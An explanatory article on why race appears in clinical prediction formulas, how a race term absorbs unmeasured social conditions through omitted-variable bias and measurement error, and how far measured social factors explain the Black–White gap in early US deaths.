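# Race as a Proxy for Social Determinants of Health in Medical Prediction

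## Race in health models and the social conditions behind it

Some of the formulas that doctors use to assess a patient's health include race as an input, along with factors such as age, sex and blood pressure, so the result can depend on whether the patient is recorded as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace many of these formulas to the United States and the United Kingdom. Since about 2019, medical societies, most of them American, have reviewed the formulas and in several cases removed race. Much of the argument rests on the idea that race is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another that researchers have not measured or have measured badly. These other variables are often social, such as poverty, pollution or unequal care.

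### Two kinds of formula

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates a patient's chance of a disease or outcome from facts about the patient. Developers usually build one by running a regression on the records of many patients whose outcomes they know. A regression is a statistical procedure that gives each recorded factor a weight based on how strongly it is associated with the outcome, and doctors apply those weights to new patients. The race term is the part of the model that changes its output according to the patient's recorded race or ethnicity. A model is race-aware if it takes recorded race as an input and race-free if it does not.

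Some risk tools adjust for race by adding points, and others by multiplying the estimate. In an American Heart Association score for the risk of dying in hospital with heart failure, any patient not recorded as Black gets three extra points, so a Black patient with the same measurements gets a lower risk estimate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020), the article that started the wider debate, reports that the association gave no reason for the adjustment. The US version of FRAX, a calculator of ten-year fracture risk, multiplied a woman's estimate by 0.43 if she was Black, 0.50 if Asian and 0.53 if Hispanic.

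The Pooled Cohort Equations, the older US equations for heart risk, can give very different estimates depending on the race entered. Lin (2021), in *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, retells the case of a multiracial man whose doctor needed to estimate his ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to decide whether a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, was appropriate. With all other inputs the same, the equations put his risk at 5.8% if he was entered as White and 17.7% if he was entered as African American. The gap comes from differences in the two groups' average outcomes in the studies behind the equations.

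A reference equation gives the measurement expected from a healthy person of a given age, sex and height. The usual example is spirometry, a test in which the patient breathes out hard into a machine that records the volume of air. Tall people have bigger lungs, so the volume means little until the doctor compares it with the expected one. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the reference population, so one healthy person in twenty falls below it (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026, *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*).

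In a reference equation for lung function, a race term changes what counts as normal. If the equation predicts less air for Black patients, a given result counts as closer to normal when the patient is Black. A race term in a prediction model reflects that a group has had some outcome more or less often than others, but one in a reference equation adds the assumption that a group's lower average is healthy for its members.

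### Race, ethnicity and ancestry

Most researchers who write about race now treat it as a social category. In *Applying Race and Ethnicity in Health Disparities Research*, Norris, Hudson and colleagues (2025) describe it as an inconsistent label that society assigns, with no intrinsic biological difference behind it beyond a few physical features people have chosen to notice. They trace scientific racial classification to the 18th century, when Carl Linnaeus and other European naturalists sorted people by appearance and continent and attached supposed personal qualities to each group. Ethnicity groups people by language, religion, customs and shared history. The labels are broad; "Pacific Islander", for instance, covers Polynesian and Micronesian peoples with distinct languages and cultural practices.

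Genetic ancestry overlaps only loosely with race. Geneticists estimate it by comparing a person's DNA with reference samples from different parts of the world, and express it as proportions. Vyas and colleagues cite studies of human populations that find more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. Some disease-causing variants, such as those for sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis, are more common in some populations, but none is confined to one racial group. Doctors may miss cystic fibrosis in Black patients if lecturers present repeated lung infections in White patients as the sign of the disease, according to *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a 2021 overview from the US health policy research organisation KFF.

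The mismatch also appears in individual cases. Glenda Roberts, a patient representative on the task force that reviewed the US kidney equation, identifies as Black, but a DNA analysis put her African ancestry at 48%. According to Lin, Roberts said that a rule based on majority ancestry would have classed her as White and put her on the transplant list sooner.

Not everyone agrees on this. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that prominent geneticists have repeatedly urged doctors to take race seriously, and a 2003 debate on the question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* ended without consensus. Norris and colleagues go further than many critics of race in medicine, arguing that estimated ancestry is no better than race for adjusting a formula applied to an individual. A middle course is to test for the relevant gene. For example, some transplant researchers have proposed replacing the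 donor's race with APOL1 genotype in the index that rates donated kidneys.

Even as a social label, race is poorly measured in the data entered into calculators. US clinicians and researchers typically use the federal government's categories, which in 2020 were five races and two ethnicities. KFF found that many institutions had gaps in their electronic records and that the entries often didn't match how patients identified themselves, most of all among people who identify as Hispanic. The categories also fit some patients badly. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a doctor should apply both the Black and the Hispanic correction to a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both, and they could find no guideline that addressed the question. FRAX gave no US estimate for Native American or multiracial patients.

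In July 2025 Medicare, the US federal health insurer, stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Medicare uses that information in a formula that rates dialysis centres by their patients' death rates. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), researchers recalculated the ratings of 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020 without race and ethnicity. Of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved into a better category, though their care had not changed.

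### Social determinants and structural racism

Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people live, work and get care that affect their health, such as income, schooling, housing and insurance. Structural racism is the set of laws, institutions and practices that distribute those conditions unequally by race. Because of this unequal distribution, race can predict illness even though it has no biological basis. In the United States, for example, race has long predicted where a family could live, and therefore what resources its neighbourhood had.

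Norris and colleagues observe that White people who live in mainly Black neighbourhoods often suffer from the same shortage of resources. This helps to separate race from living conditions, and it is what one would expect if the harm comes from the place. It does not show how much of any particular racial gap is due to place, which differs by disease and has to be measured.

Social conditions can physically change the body. Norris and colleagues describe how chronic stress can disturb hormones, inflammation and the immune system, and can alter how genes work without changing the genes. Poor food, toxic surroundings and lack of medical care also have physical effects. A difference between groups in a blood test or lung measurement may therefore be real and still have social causes. Earlier researchers often missed this possibility. Horsfall and colleagues describe how 19th-century investigators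 who found lower lung volumes in Black Americans attributed them to innate biology and overlooked malnutrition and bad living conditions.

Race is a crude proxy for these social conditions. A race term gives the same adjustment to a Black patient who grew up beside a motorway without health insurance and to one who grew up in a wealthy suburb with a family doctor. A poor White patient with the same history as the first patient gets no adjustment.

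### What has changed since 2019

Medical students led the early campaign against race terms, which Adibi and Sadatsafavi say gained force after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and the Black Lives Matter protests that followed. In June 2020, Vyas and colleagues published an article online that listed thirteen tools from eight specialties, with the race term in each and the harm it might do. The Doris Duke Foundation, in *Resources for Journalists*, credits the article with raising national awareness of the issue. The list was partial, and Durham (2025) reported that as of March 2025, 42 risk calculators, 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one therapy recommendation still involved race or ethnicity in some way.

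Medical bodies have revised four well-known groups of tools:

- **Kidney function.** In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a refitted equation without race, in place of one that had reported better kidney function for Black patients at the same blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle.
- **Birth after caesarean.** Also in 2021, researchers in a US government-funded network released a new calculator of the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, without the old version's deductions for African American and Hispanic women.
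- **Heart risk.** The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which appeared in 2023, leave race out. They estimate risk over both 10 and 30 years and cover heart failure as well, as Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) notes.
- **Lung function.** In 2023 the American and European societies for lung medicine endorsed a single reference equation for everybody, which averages across the racial groups in the data.

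Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that professional societies refused to remove race from the calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fracture, arguing that the loss of accuracy would fall unfairly on underserved groups. The position on fractures is less clear, because Adibi and Sadatsafavi also count a report from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research among those that recommended revising race-based algorithms or removing race from them.

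Still, more and more specialties and hospitals have stopped using tools that adjust for race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026). Clinics do not all adopt a society's recommendation at once, though. Five years after the new kidney equation appeared, McGovern reported in *From Equation to Equity* (2026) that health systems had adopted it unevenly.

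### Prediction without explanation

Vyas and colleagues grant that the developers followed a defensible logic in including race because it correlated with the outcome in the data. They object that nobody can tell whether race belongs in a model without knowing why the groups differ. If the cause were genetic, and genes tracked race reliably, separate adjustments might be justified, but they think such cases are very unlikely. Where the cause is racism and its physical effects, an adjustment does not address the cause, and it may lead clinicians to withhold care and to see disparities as "immutable facts". They want anyone who builds or uses a race adjustment to ask whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequity.

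Vyas and colleagues make a case that is stronger on logic than on measured harm. They mostly describe harm that a tool "could" or "may" do. That harm can follow from either a lower or a higher risk estimate. The heart failure score rates Black patients as lower risk, which might make them less likely to see a specialist. The thoracic surgeons' calculator raised a Black patient's estimated risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586%, which might keep them from getting the operation. Whether a race term harms patients depends on the decision that doctors base on it. Vyas and colleagues do not want medicine to ignore race altogether, and they regard it as vital in statistics that describe who is ill.

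Supporters of keeping race in prediction models cite accuracy. A 2023 study, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, describes the concern that leaving race out makes predictions worse for everyone and may particularly disadvantage minority patients. The thoracic surgeons who built the bypass calculator kept race because it was associated with outcomes, and acknowledged that they did not know why.

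A model's accuracy includes both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur, overall or within a group. Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. Poor accuracy alone can be reason to reject a race term. For example, the STONE score for kidney stones gave extra points to non-Black patients, but when other researchers tested it on new patients, race did not predict stones. A race term can also meet both standards without showing what causes the difference between racial groups.

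Suppose the 17.7% risk estimate were perfectly calibrated, so that 177 of every thousand African American men with these measurements developed cardiovascular disease within ten years, compared with 58 of every thousand White men with the same measurements. A doctor would have a sound reason to discuss a statin with an African American man who had these measurements, but would not know whether the 119 additional cases per thousand came from worse treatment, harder lives or something inherited, or whether any of these affected him. If the conditions behind those cases improved, the equation would keep adding the same amount for race until someone refitted it.

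## How a race term picks up factors the model does not measure

If a regression model leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the coefficients of any recorded variables correlated with it pick up part of its effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When the missing variable is a social condition correlated with race, and race is in the model, the race term includes part of that condition's effect.

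### A worked example

Suppose the ten-year risk of a disease is 5% for people without hardship and 15% for people with it, whatever their race. Hardship affects 20% of people in group A and 60% of people in group B. The average risk is therefore 7% in group A (20% of the group at 15%, the rest at 5%) and 11% in group B.

Developers who have data on race but not on hardship will fit a model that predicts a 7% risk for everyone in group A, where 20% of people face hardship, and 11% for everyone in group B, where 60% do. The race term is therefore 4 percentage points. Race itself has no effect on risk in this example, because two people in the same circumstances have the same risk. The 4 points are the effect of hardship, 10 points, multiplied by the difference in how common it is, 60% minus 20%. The same multiplication gives the bias from any single omitted variable, as long as the model has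 no other inputs.

The table follows 1,000 people, 800 in A and 200 in B.

| Patient | People | True risk | Prediction from race alone | Prediction from neither race nor hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no hardship | 640 | 5% | 7% | 7.8% |
| A, hardship | 160 | 15% | 7% | 7.8% |
| B, no hardship | 80 | 5% | 11% | 7.8% |
| B, hardship | 120 | 15% | 11% | 7.8% |

The model with race is perfectly calibrated within each group, but its prediction is wrong for every individual. It predicts an 11% risk for a patient in B without hardship, more than double the true risk. If doctors offered a preventive drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they would treat all of group B, including 80 people at low risk, and miss 160 people in group A whose true risk is 15%. Most people with hardship are in A because A is the larger group.

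Removing race does not solve the problem. A model with neither variable predicts 7.8% for everybody, which understates group B's average by 3.2 points and overstates group A's by 0.8. With the same threshold, doctors would treat nobody. If developers add an accurate record of hardship, the model predicts 5% or 15% depending on the patient's hardship, and the race term falls to zero. *Out of the box* (Kozik, 2026) describes a similar result in a US study of severe asthma, where accounting for community, socioeconomic and environmental variables removed the gap in emergency visits between Black patients and others.

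Medical records rarely describe hardship accurately, though. Suppose they include a yes-or-no hardship flag that, in both groups, is wrong for 20% of people with hardship and 20% of people without it. Of every 100 people in group A, 20 have hardship. The records flag 16 of them and 16 of the 80 without hardship, so half of the flagged people do not have hardship, and the average risk among the flagged is 10.0%. Of every 100 people in group B, 48 are flagged correctly and 8 wrongly, and the average risk among the flagged is 13.6%. Among the unflagged, the average risk is 5.6% in group A and 7.7% in group B.

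A hardship flag is more likely to be correct in a racial group where hardship is common, and a missing flag is more likely to be a mistake. Race therefore still predicts the disease among people with the same flag status, although it has no effect of its own.

### The general formula

The same thing happens with any imperfect measure. Suppose that, apart from a constant, the outcome equals g × S. Here S is the true social condition, and g is how much the outcome rises for each unit of S. The two groups' averages of S differ by d. The developers have only a noisy measure of S, and k is its within-group reliability, meaning the share of the variation in the measure, among people of the same group, that reflects real differences in S. A perfect measure has a k of 1 and pure noise has a k of 0. Then:

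**race term = g × d × (1 − k)**

The formula holds because random error weakens the link between the measure and the outcome, so the measure's regression weight is g × k instead of g. But the errors cancel out in the group averages, so the groups still differ by d on the measure, and the measure accounts for g × k × d of the gap in their outcomes. The whole gap is g × d, and the regression assigns the remainder to race, the only other variable in the model that separates the groups.

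In the example, g is 10 points and d is 0.4. With no measure of hardship, k is 0 and the race term is 4 points. For a yes-or-no flag, k is the squared correlation between the flag and true hardship within the groups. The flag that was right for four people in five has a k of 0.28. Including it in a linear regression reduces the race term by little more than a quarter, to 2.9 points, though many researchers would consider such a flag a decent control for hardship.

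The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to race, which may not be true for income. If group B families have less wealth than group A families with the same income, income understates hardship in B, and the race term absorbs that difference as well.

van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, prove a version of this result in which the group can also have an effect of its own, which is simply added to g × d × (1 − k). They applied it to Dutch schools, where teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each child at about age twelve. Among children with the same test score, an increase of one standard deviation in parents' income went with a 2.8-point higher chance of a recommendation for at least the college track. It looked as if teachers favoured richer children. But a test score is a noisy measure of ability, and richer children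 score higher on average, so some of the income gap could come from the noise. When the researchers corrected for it by using a second test, the gap fell to 1.6 points. Across three methods of correction, measurement error explained 35% to 43% of the original gap. The rest may be bias, or something else that neither test measured.

Adding more patients to a data set does not correct for poorly measured confounders. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for recorded temperature, the link between ice cream and deaths disappeared. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, the link stayed statistically significant, as it did in 92% of 10,000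 repeat simulations. A larger sample makes this kind of false positive more likely, because the regression can detect a smaller leftover association. With 30,000 observations and fairly weak correlations, the false-positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%, even at a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable. A race term that remains "significant after adjustment" in a data set of a million patients is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond imperfect adjustment.

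Researchers have drawn different conclusions from such leftover differences. Kaufman, Cooper and McGee (1997), in *Socioeconomic status and health in blacks and whites*, observed that investigators often suggested a genetic difference when a gap between Black and White people persisted after adjustment for socioeconomic status, and argued that this inference was generally unwarranted. Others have interpreted the same kind of result as discrimination. *Dangers of residual confounding* found that any two of cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education remained positively associated after adjustment for the third, and attributed this to measurement error rather than discrimination. The formula is consistent with each of these interpretations, and a leftover race term alone supports neither a genetic cause nor present-day bias.

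### What else a race term can absorb

Racial groups can differ in more than hardship. *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) presents a 14-member expert panel's conclusions on race in prediction models. It describes race as a possible proxy for socioeconomic, environmental, cultural and genetic factors and for the interactions between them. If a model omits several of these factors, the race term is roughly the sum of what each would contribute, and some contributions can be negative.

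In a model that predicts type 2 diabetes, a single number for race combines genetic, social and diagnostic factors. Ladin and colleagues report that among Americans with prediabetes, Black patients are about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* (Cromer, Cobran and colleagues, 2026) describes the disease as highly heritable, with several biological routes to it, and inherited risk for these routes varies with genetic ancestry. Social conditions are also strongly associated with diabetes and with obesity, one of its main causes, and both the size and the direction of the association can vary between populations. Doctors also underdiagnose diabetes in marginalised groups.

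A race term can also pick up differences in body proportions, at least in models of lung function. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations (2025)* found that height alone does not capture the racial differences in lung capacity. A race term can pick up unequal treatment too. If doctors prescribed a preventive drug less often to patients in group B than to similar patients in group A, more people in B would fall ill, and a model without prescription data would include that difference in its race term.

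Biased records can push the race term in either direction. Label bias occurs when the outcome used to train a model is recorded differently for different groups. Suppose that doctors diagnose every case of the disease in group A but only two thirds of the cases in group B. The true risks are still 7% and 11%, but the recorded rates are 7% and 7.3%, so the race term shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.3. Developers might then conclude that race didn't matter. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual measures of model performance cannot detect this error, because they compare the predictions with the same faulty records.

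A model's inputs can also be biased. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and work less well on Black patients than on White ones. In a model that uses oxygen readings, a race term would partly correct for the device's error rather than reflect a difference in the patients' health.

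Broad racial categories hide large differences within them. Diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients, but US records usually label both "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 groups across 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department, where patients could choose a more specific label. Groups within the same broad category differed in their outcome rates, their symptoms, and how symptoms related to outcomes. The accuracy of clinical risk scores often varied more within a broad category than between categories.

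A race term for "Asian" therefore depends on who was in the data. Among the Boston patients who gave a specific answer, almost five times as many were Chinese as Indian. A diabetes model fitted to those patients would have an "Asian" term close to the Chinese rate and would underestimate Indian patients' risk. A model fitted in a city with a large Indian population would have a different "Asian" term.

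### Why the size of the race term does not reveal its cause

Suppose the unmeasured factor in the worked example were a gene variant instead of hardship. If the variant added 10 points of risk and were carried by 20% of group A and 60% of group B, every number would stay the same, including the 4-point race term. A better test for the variant would then be useful and better housing would not, but no one could tell the two cases apart from data on race and disease alone.

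This problem is usually called confounding. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) defines a confounder as a variable that causes both the exposure under study and the outcome. Researchers estimating the effect of an exposure should generally adjust for its confounders. They should not adjust for mediators, which are steps between the exposure and the outcome, or for colliders, which are common effects of two other variables. Developers of prediction models have no reason to follow these rules. They keep whatever variables improve the predictions, so the weights in the finished model do not measure causal effects.

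Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading the coefficients of adjustment variables as their whole effects. The name refers to the table in which medical papers usually list the result for every variable in a regression. Their example is a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The regression adjusts for age and smoking, which might affect both infection and stroke, so the coefficient for HIV estimates its whole effect. The coefficient for smoking does not, because the regression holds HIV status constant and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. If an unrecorded factor also leads people to smoke and independently causes strokes, the coefficients for smoking and age become biased, while the one for HIV remains sound.

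A race term in a clinical prediction model is like smoking in this study. Suppose that half of hardship's 10-point effect occurs because hardship raises blood pressure. For the same patients, the race term would be 4 points in a model with race alone and at most 2 points in a model that adds blood pressure but not hardship. It would probably be lower still, since blood pressure also partly indicates who has hardship. Ladin and colleagues add that a variable's weight in a valid prediction model can even have the opposite sign to its true causal effect.

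Comparing race terms across calculators is therefore of little use. A large term may come from a model with few other inputs, and a small term from a model that includes many consequences of hardship, such as high blood pressure, kidney disease and smoking.

### Prediction and explanation

Defenders of race-aware models can accept all of this. According to Ladin and colleagues, explaining an outcome requires identifying its causes, but predicting it requires only that the associations in the data remain stable in other, similarly selected groups of patients. The 11% for group B in the worked example is the correct average whatever causes it.

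*What is the general Welfare? (2025)* argues that a social category can be a useful predictor just as a biological one can, because a predictor only needs to be statistically associated with the outcome. This is correct as a point about prediction. The common objection that race does not belong in risk models because it is a social concept rather than a biological one is therefore relevant only if it concerns something else, such as what doctors and patients will infer from seeing race in the formula.

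The stability requirement is hard to meet, however, and whether it holds depends on the causes. If doctors use the race-only model in a town where hardship affects 20% of both groups, it will still predict an 11% risk for group B, whose average risk there is 7%. A model based on hardship itself would remain accurate for everyone, because hardship raises risk in the same way in both places. Developers who do not know what their race term stands for cannot tell in advance where it will fail. Ladin and colleagues urge great caution before using a model in a markedly different population.

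### Whether race is a cause

So far the example has treated hardship as the cause and race as a marker of who is likely to suffer it. Some scholars think race can never be more than a marker. In the statistical theory of causation that most medical researchers use, a cause is something one could in principle change while keeping everything else the same. The statistician Paul Holland and others have argued that the idea of changing a person's race in this way makes no sense. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* calls this objection a rather technical methodological issue, and defends the use of well-designed experiments to test for at least some kinds of discrimination. In research on air pollution, *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* treats a person's race as a proxy for residential segregation rather than a direct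 cause of the pollution they breathe.

Other scholars regard race as a cause that acts through racism. If landlords and employers treat people in group B worse because of their race, and this leads to hardship and then disease, race is part of the causal chain. Ladin and colleagues write that race can cause outcomes only indirectly, through the health effects of racism. They also say that race can be a proxy for unmeasured causes, so in their view a single race term may reflect both.

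Holland's objection still needs an answer, and much of the work on one comes from studies of discrimination, in which researchers change what an employer or official sees instead of trying to change anyone's race. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with White-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) observes that such studies hold everything except race equal. Critics reply that race in society comes with a neighbourhood, a school and a history, and that a comparison without these no longer compares race.

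Leavitt argues that causal effects can be measured by comparing a decision-maker's responses either to two people who differ only in race, or to two people who also differ in the ways their groups typically do. The choice of comparison can change the result. In a campaign experiment that Leavitt reanalysed, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were equal, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

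This framework describes how people respond to others, so it applies directly to a doctor who treats patients differently. It applies to disease risk only by analogy, but the analogy is still helpful. In the worked example, an A patient and a B patient with the same hardship have the same risk, while the average A patient and the average B patient differ by 4 points. Someone who says that race has no effect on the disease is making the first comparison, and someone who says that it raises the risk by 4 points is making the second.

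Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer another way to describe race as a cause. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. Red is a more general description of the same cause. They suggest that race is likewise a general description of many more specific attributes and social relations, and can be a cause because those are causes. Their approach does not settle which attributes are part of race and which are only correlated with it, and they accept that this is partly a moral judgment.

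Whether race is only a marker or acts through racism makes no difference to a clinical prediction model's numbers, but it changes what researchers can conclude from them. Suppose they add a perfect measure of hardship and the race term falls to zero. If race is only a marker, they have found the cause and need not consider race further. If race acts through racism, they have found how it acts but still have to explain why hardship is three times as common in group B. For a similar reason, Kozik objects to the habit of treating social conditions as confounders to adjust away, when they are causes that researchers could measure and governments could change.

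*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* suggests that the meaning of a race term may depend on when researchers measure a person's circumstances. Poverty at birth may be a confounder, since it reflects what happened to earlier generations. Adult income, which studies use more often, is better seen as a mediator, because it comes after a lifetime of being treated as a member of a racial group. A race term adjusted for adult income may therefore underestimate the total effect of race on health, because it omits the effect that passes through income. It may also overestimate the effect that does not pass through income, because income is a poor measure of hardship.

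## How much of the racial gap measured social conditions explain

One way to find out how much of a race term comes from social conditions is to add measures of some of those conditions to the regression and see how far the racial difference shrinks. In a large American study of early deaths, the difference between Black and White adults disappeared after this adjustment.

*Social determinants of health and premature death among adults in the USA* (Bundy, Mills and colleagues, 2023) used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which US government health workers interview and examine a new national sample every two years. The study linked 48,170 participants aged 20 to 74, who joined between 1999 and 2018, to national death records through 2019. Over a median follow-up of 9.7 years, 3,194 participants died before the age of 75. After adjustment for age and gender, deaths before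 75 per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) numbered 852 among Black adults, 546 among White adults and 445 among Hispanic adults. Black and White death rates were similar until about the age of 40 and then diverged.

Researchers usually measure such a gap with the hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another at the same age. The Black–White ratio was 1.59, meaning that Black adults died early at a 59% higher rate than White adults. Adjusting for eight social measures lowered the ratio to 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

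Each measure was either favourable or unfavourable. The table shows how common the unfavourable value was, how strongly it predicted early death when the model also included the other seven measures, and how much of the Black–White gap it accounted for.

| Unfavourable condition | Black adults | White adults | Hazard ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family income below three times the poverty line | 67.2% | 41.0% | 1.45 | 23.6% |
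| Government health insurance or none | 49.7% | 28.3% | 1.45 | 18.8% |
| Not married or living with a partner | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.37 | 18.1% |
| Not working, studying or retired | 26.3% | 17.8% | 2.15 | 15.9% |
| Less than a high school education | 22.7% | 10.4% | 1.43 | 10.6% |
| Some difficulty affording or getting food | 34.9% | 15.4% | 1.21 | 9.4% |
| Does not own home | 52.9% | 25.4% | 1.04 | 2.4% |
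| No regular place for medical care | 24.4% | 17.1% | 1.00 | 0.0% |

These conditions tend to occur together in the same people. About 28% of White adults and 9% of Black adults had none of the eight, while 4% of White adults and 16% of Black adults had six or more. People with six or more died early at 7.8 times the rate of people with none.

### How mediation analysis divides a gap

The shares in the table come from mediation analysis, a set of methods for estimating how much of an exposure's effect passes through a mediator. *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016) describes two common versions. In the difference method, researchers run a regression without the mediator to get the exposure's total effect, then add the mediator to get the direct effect. The drop in the exposure's coefficient is the effect that passes through the mediator. In the product method, researchers multiply the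 exposure's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. With ordinary linear regression, both methods give the same answer.

In the earlier worked example, both methods give the 4 points by which the race term fell when hardship entered the model.

Bundy and colleagues used a more complex method that handles all eight mediators at once, but the product method comes close to their figures. Hazard ratios multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms, which add. Low income was 26.2 percentage points more common among Black adults, and the logarithm of its hazard ratio is 0.37, so their product is about 0.097. The hazard ratio for the whole gap is 1.59, and its logarithm is 0.46. By this rough method, low income therefore accounts for about 21% of the gap, compared with the published 23.6%.

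A condition has to be both harmful and unequally distributed to explain much of the gap. Being out of work had by far the highest hazard ratio, but it was only 8.5 percentage points more common among Black adults. Home ownership differed most between the groups but explained almost nothing. Housing could still matter, because people who did not own their homes had a 71% higher rate of early death before the model included the other measures. Most of that difference overlapped with income, work and the other conditions.

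### Illness as a cause of unemployment

These shares describe causes only under four strong assumptions, which VanderWeele lists. Researchers must control for anything that confounds the exposure with the outcome, the exposure with the mediator, or the mediator with the outcome. The exposure must also not affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome.

VanderWeele uses a randomised trial of talking therapy for depression to show how mediation analysis can go wrong. Patients who had the therapy were less depressed three months later, but more of them were also taking antidepressants, so researchers wondered whether the therapy worked only by getting people to take the drugs. A simple mediation analysis of the trial makes antidepressants look as if they cause depression, probably because the patients who took them were in more difficult circumstances to begin with. Randomising the therapy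 did not prevent this, because the trial did not randomise who took antidepressants.

Poor health could distort the survey results in a similar way. The out-of-work group made up 20% of participants, far more than the share of people looking for a job at any one time, so it presumably included many who were too ill to work. Someone who gave up a job because of heart failure and died two years later would count as an unemployed person who died early. Government insurance raises the same problem, since Americans under 65 generally qualify for Medicare only through disability or a few serious illnesses. Bundy and colleagues think government insurance is unlikely to directly raise the risk of death.

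Work and insurance together account for about 35% of the gap. If Black adults fall ill earlier, and illness changes their work and insurance status, then adjusting for these factors partly adjusts for illness, and the analysis overstates the effect of jobs and insurance. A common check is to drop deaths in the first few years of follow-up, which removes many people who were already seriously ill at the interview. Bundy and colleagues instead describe sensitivity analyses that varied the age limit and the survey period.

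*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* acknowledges that illness can lower income and schooling, but judges that most of the evidence points from social position to health. An illness that leads to job loss may also stem from earlier poverty. But a single interview cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the 35% is better read as an upper estimate.

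The assumption about confounders caused by the exposure is even harder to satisfy when the exposure is race. Growing up in a segregated neighbourhood can lower a person's adult income and directly damage their health, and segregation itself results from how society treats race. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality*, a study of Louisiana's industrial corridor, acknowledges that it could not rule out such factors. Mostly Black areas there had heavier emissions, but air pollution did not consistently account for the racial gap in COVID-19 outcomes.

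VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, argue that in some circumstances the race coefficient in a model that adjusts for early-life social position can represent the inequality that would remain if early-life conditions were equal across racial groups. This more modest reading does not require imagining a change in a person's race. Bundy and colleagues measured conditions in adulthood, so this reading does not fully fit their 1.00.

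### What a ratio of 1.00 means

The measurement-error formula in the previous section implies that crude measures should leave some of the gap unexplained. The eight measures used here were crude yes-or-no categories. The income measure, for example, grouped families with no income with families just under three times the poverty line. It is therefore a little surprising that the eight measures removed the whole gap.

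One possible reason is that illness inflated the adjustment and happened to offset the crudeness of the measures. Another is that Black adults would have lower early mortality than White adults if their circumstances were truly equal. The published figures are consistent with both explanations, and with the simpler one that the eight measures captured nearly everything that mattered.

"Fully explained" also describes an average. The confidence interval allows for a remaining difference of about 10% in either direction, and gaps could exist in particular groups even if the overall ratio is 1.00. The survey also excluded people in prison, and because Black Americans are more likely to be imprisoned, Bundy and colleagues think they may have underestimated the original difference.

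Calling a health disparity "explained" can also wrongly suggest that it does not exist. *Types of predictor variables*, a section of an online statistics textbook, warns that researchers can reach this conclusion by adjusting for a mediator such as socioeconomic status. It cites a 2020 study by Yehia and colleagues, which adjusted for several demographic variables and concluded that race was unrelated to deaths from COVID-19. It also cites a later paper by Katikireddi and colleagues that disputed this conclusion. Adjustment does not change the fact that Black adults in the national survey died early at a 59% higher rate.

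### A gap that adjustment made wider

Hispanic adults had worse social conditions than White adults on nearly every measure. About 42% had less than a high school education, compared with 10% of White adults, and 59% had government insurance or none, compared with 28%. Even so, their rate of early death was lower, with a hazard ratio of 0.84. Adjusting for the eight measures lowered the ratio to 0.50, meaning that Hispanic adults died early at half the rate of White adults in similar circumstances.

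Researchers call this pattern the Hispanic paradox. Bundy and colleagues suggest that social behaviour and cultural values they did not measure may protect health. Part of the difference could also be an artefact, because the US register does not record deaths abroad, so anyone who moved away and died there would count as alive.

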